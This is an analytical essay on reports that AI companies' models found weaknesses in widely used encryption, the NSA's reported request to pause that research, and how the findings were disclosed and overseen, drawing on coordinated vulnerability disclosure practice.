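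The companies did not name the affected methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither they nor the government has explained whether the findings break those methods completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

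Many people confused these findings with papers Anthropic published on 30 November about theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods. The companies said the secret findings were unrelated to those papers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the papers interesting but saw no threat to encryption in use.

In July, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two other attacks its researchers developed using Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other was on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. Anthropic seems to publish its results unless they might endanger someone. This rule is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the results that matter most.

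### The private reports and the request to pause

VandeHei reports that in private talks during the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent Google" told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies confirm only that they "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government. They will not publish exact discovery dates, so nobody outside can check how prompt they were. The public accounts don't name any of the staff involved in the reports, though OpenAI's cyber evaluation lead would be an obvious contact.

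The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Three days later, Reuters reported that the NSA had asked Google too (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). Its two sources said that all three companies had paused. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. Anthropic's November papers also seem inconsistent with a pause that reportedly began in October, though its researchers may have finished them earlier, or the request may not have covered them.

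Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules and had shown them to the companies. The rules would require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking findings, and make companies limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in August, "We want access to all the models". A first look at findings would go further than access to models, because it would also cover what researchers learn by using them.

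Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Compulsory rules would face legal obstacles. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 limited classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would not ordinarily include a company's own research. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict strong encryption and largely failed. A voluntary system has a better precedent. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send papers to the NSA before publication but remain free to ignore its objections.

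According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it isn't slowing AI. That doesn't settle whether the NSA made the request, because cryptography is a small part of these companies' work. An agency could ask them to stop that part and still believe it was not slowing AI as a whole.

The table separates what the parties have confirmed from what rests on unnamed sources.

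| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Companies tell the NSA and CAISI about their progress | Companies confirm that they told the government. The dates and agencies come from press reports |
| October | Anthropic puts cryptography research on hold | Reported by one unnamed source |
| November | Google's research nearly stops | Reported by unnamed sources |
| Not established | OpenAI pauses its research | Reported by unnamed sources |
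| 2 December | NSA publishes its warning and guidance | Confirmed |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | Confirmed |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules | Reported by two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | NSA says it isn't slowing AI | Public denial |

### A week of mixed warnings

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include those holding classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Some already faced a 1 January deadline under an existing programme. The agency revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, and wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Eight technology companies, including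 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the guidance that night.

The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages. The fuller wording quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) makes them easier to reconcile. The NSA was describing the new findings and future quantum computers together, and it noted that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A message that must stay secret for 20 years can therefore be at risk today even if nobody can read it yet.

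NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was less helpful. Late on 3 December it posted a short statement in which it named no affected method and did not appear to address the secret findings, according to Soghoian. It did promise a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

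Experts began guessing in public which methods had failed, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. By 5 December a US official was assuring reporters that nobody was emptying people's bank accounts and that there was no reason to stockpile food. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' joint statement that day as part of a coordinated attempt to calm people. The White House promoted the joint statement on social media, along with one from the intelligence director, Jay Clayton.

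### What the joint statement commits the companies to

Anthropic and OpenAI described some measures they had already taken and others still under way:

- **Their own systems.** They will move to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and will finish critical systems earlier.
- **The findings.** They have restricted access and are not publishing their methods.
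- **Model security.** They have tightened security around their most capable models.
- **Safeguards.** They are strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models, so that these don't help to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

They announced no pause and did not mention the NSA's reported request. They defended the research, writing that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. But the promise about internal models could have some of the effect of a pause. If a company's own models refuse to look for new attacks, its researchers can continue only with a model exempt from that safeguard, and it is unclear from the statement who would get one.

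The companies gave a date only for their promise about their own systems. They did not say when they would name the affected methods, or who would decide. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", which suggests that officials strongly influenced the timing, though they may not have had the final say.

OpenAI's Sam Altman went further on a podcast broadcast the next day. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine "who sees what when" in this field. No published law or order gives the NSA that power over private research, so the companies could probably have refused a request. But they had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could take a model off the market.

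### Whether the secrecy was justified

Keeping an attack's method secret, hiding the fact that a weakness exists, and stopping the research are three separate decisions. The method should clearly stay secret for now. A software maker can often repair an ordinary flaw with one update, but replacing a form of encryption means changing programs, devices and keys in thousands of organisations. A foreign intelligence service that had the method could exploit it until the replacement was finished. A rival that learned even the name of the affected encryption would know where to direct its own models, but defenders also need the name to decide which systems to upgrade first.

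Silence about the existence of a weakness is harder to defend. NIST published its first finished post-quantum standards in August 2024, so officials already had something to recommend when the companies came to them. The NSA's advice in December did not identify a broken method, and the agency could have given much the same advice in the autumn. An organisation that bought equipment with older encryption in September may now have to replace it early. Anything it sent in the meantime could also be stored in a foreign archive until someone can decrypt it.

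Officials can reply that other countries would learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find. They also needed time to check the findings and write guidance. VandeHei reports that officials issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected, which suggests the NSA was not the main cause of the delay. Without the discovery dates, it is impossible to say how much of the wait was necessary.

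Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She said nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The findings support this, since two companies made them separately. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

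A pause also loses time. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A general lead of 90 days doesn't mean that a Chinese laboratory would find the same weaknesses 90 days later, because it would have to look in the right place and have enough computing power. But if those estimates are even roughly right, a long pause would use up much of the time that secrecy was supposed to provide.

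The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If they were right, more research at a poorly guarded company could help China more than China's own researchers would. This is a good reason to move the work to a small, well-protected team, which was part of the reported request, but a much weaker reason to stop the work altogether or to exclude foreign cryptographers. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

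### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

People who find flaws in software face a similar problem, and over the years they have developed a standard way to handle it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually works like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker of the software.
2. The finder sets a date for publication, or agrees one with the maker.
3. The maker repairs the flaw and sends out an update.
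4. The finder publishes the details on the agreed date, in many cases even if the maker has not finished.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45. Finders adopted deadlines because some makers left flaws unrepaired while nobody else knew about them. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. The announcement gives no technical details, but it tells users that a problem exists, and the maker knows they have been told.

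Weaknesses in mathematics don't fit this model neatly. There is no single maker to notify, and replacing encryption across the internet takes far longer than 90 days. But cryptographers have adapted the practice before. In February 2017 researchers told the chipmaker Infineon about a flaw in how its chips generated encryption keys, which affected hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards. The researchers agreed from the start to wait eight months before announcing it.

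People can't plan properly for a weak cryptographic method unless they know which one it is, but naming it doesn't guarantee that they will act. SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, is an example. Cryptographers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005. Twelve years later, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI carried out a real one, and held back their code for 90 days. Despite this long warning, many organisations still hadn't replaced SHA-1 when the real attack came.

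Anthropic and OpenAI could set one date for naming the affected encryption and a later one for publishing the method. Someone would need the power to extend those dates if upgrades were going badly. The NSA should not have that power alone, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, and a weakness that stays secret can help it read foreign messages.

### Who could have checked the decision

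Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses before the companies reported them. There is no public evidence that it did, and its warning in December suggests that it did not simply want to keep them for its own use. But only people with access to classified information could find out whether it knew. The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

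Independent cryptographers could have tested the companies' claims. In *some notes about anthropics new results*, a July post about Anthropic's published attacks, Matthew Green (2026) explained that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to assess. A computer can check the proof, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real system. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the secret findings have sworn not to discuss them, and would risk losing access if they did. They may have given the companies and the NSA excellent advice, but they can't tell the public if it was ignored.

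According to VandeHei, CAISI, which is part of NIST, also knew about the findings. It is unclear whether CAISI told NIST's cryptographers, who would have to revise the standards. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an encryption crisis. If that is right, the NSA is both the agency best able to check the findings and the one with the clearest interest in keeping them secret.

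The House and Senate intelligence committees are the most obvious outside check. They can question NSA officials in closed hearings, see classified documents and issue subpoenas. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA could argue that a request to pause private research is part of its work protecting government systems, not an intelligence activity. The committees could reasonably answer that a weakness in widely used encryption affects both kinds of work.

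There is no public sign that either committee knew before December. Neither VandeHei's account of the private talks nor the report by Caputo and colleagues mentions a briefing. This is weak evidence that the committees didn't know, because they rarely announce classified briefings. Even if some members knew, they could not have told colleagues drafting AI bills that the NSA was reportedly already restraining research. The committee chairs could now publish the date of their first briefing, if they had one, without revealing anything about the mathematics.
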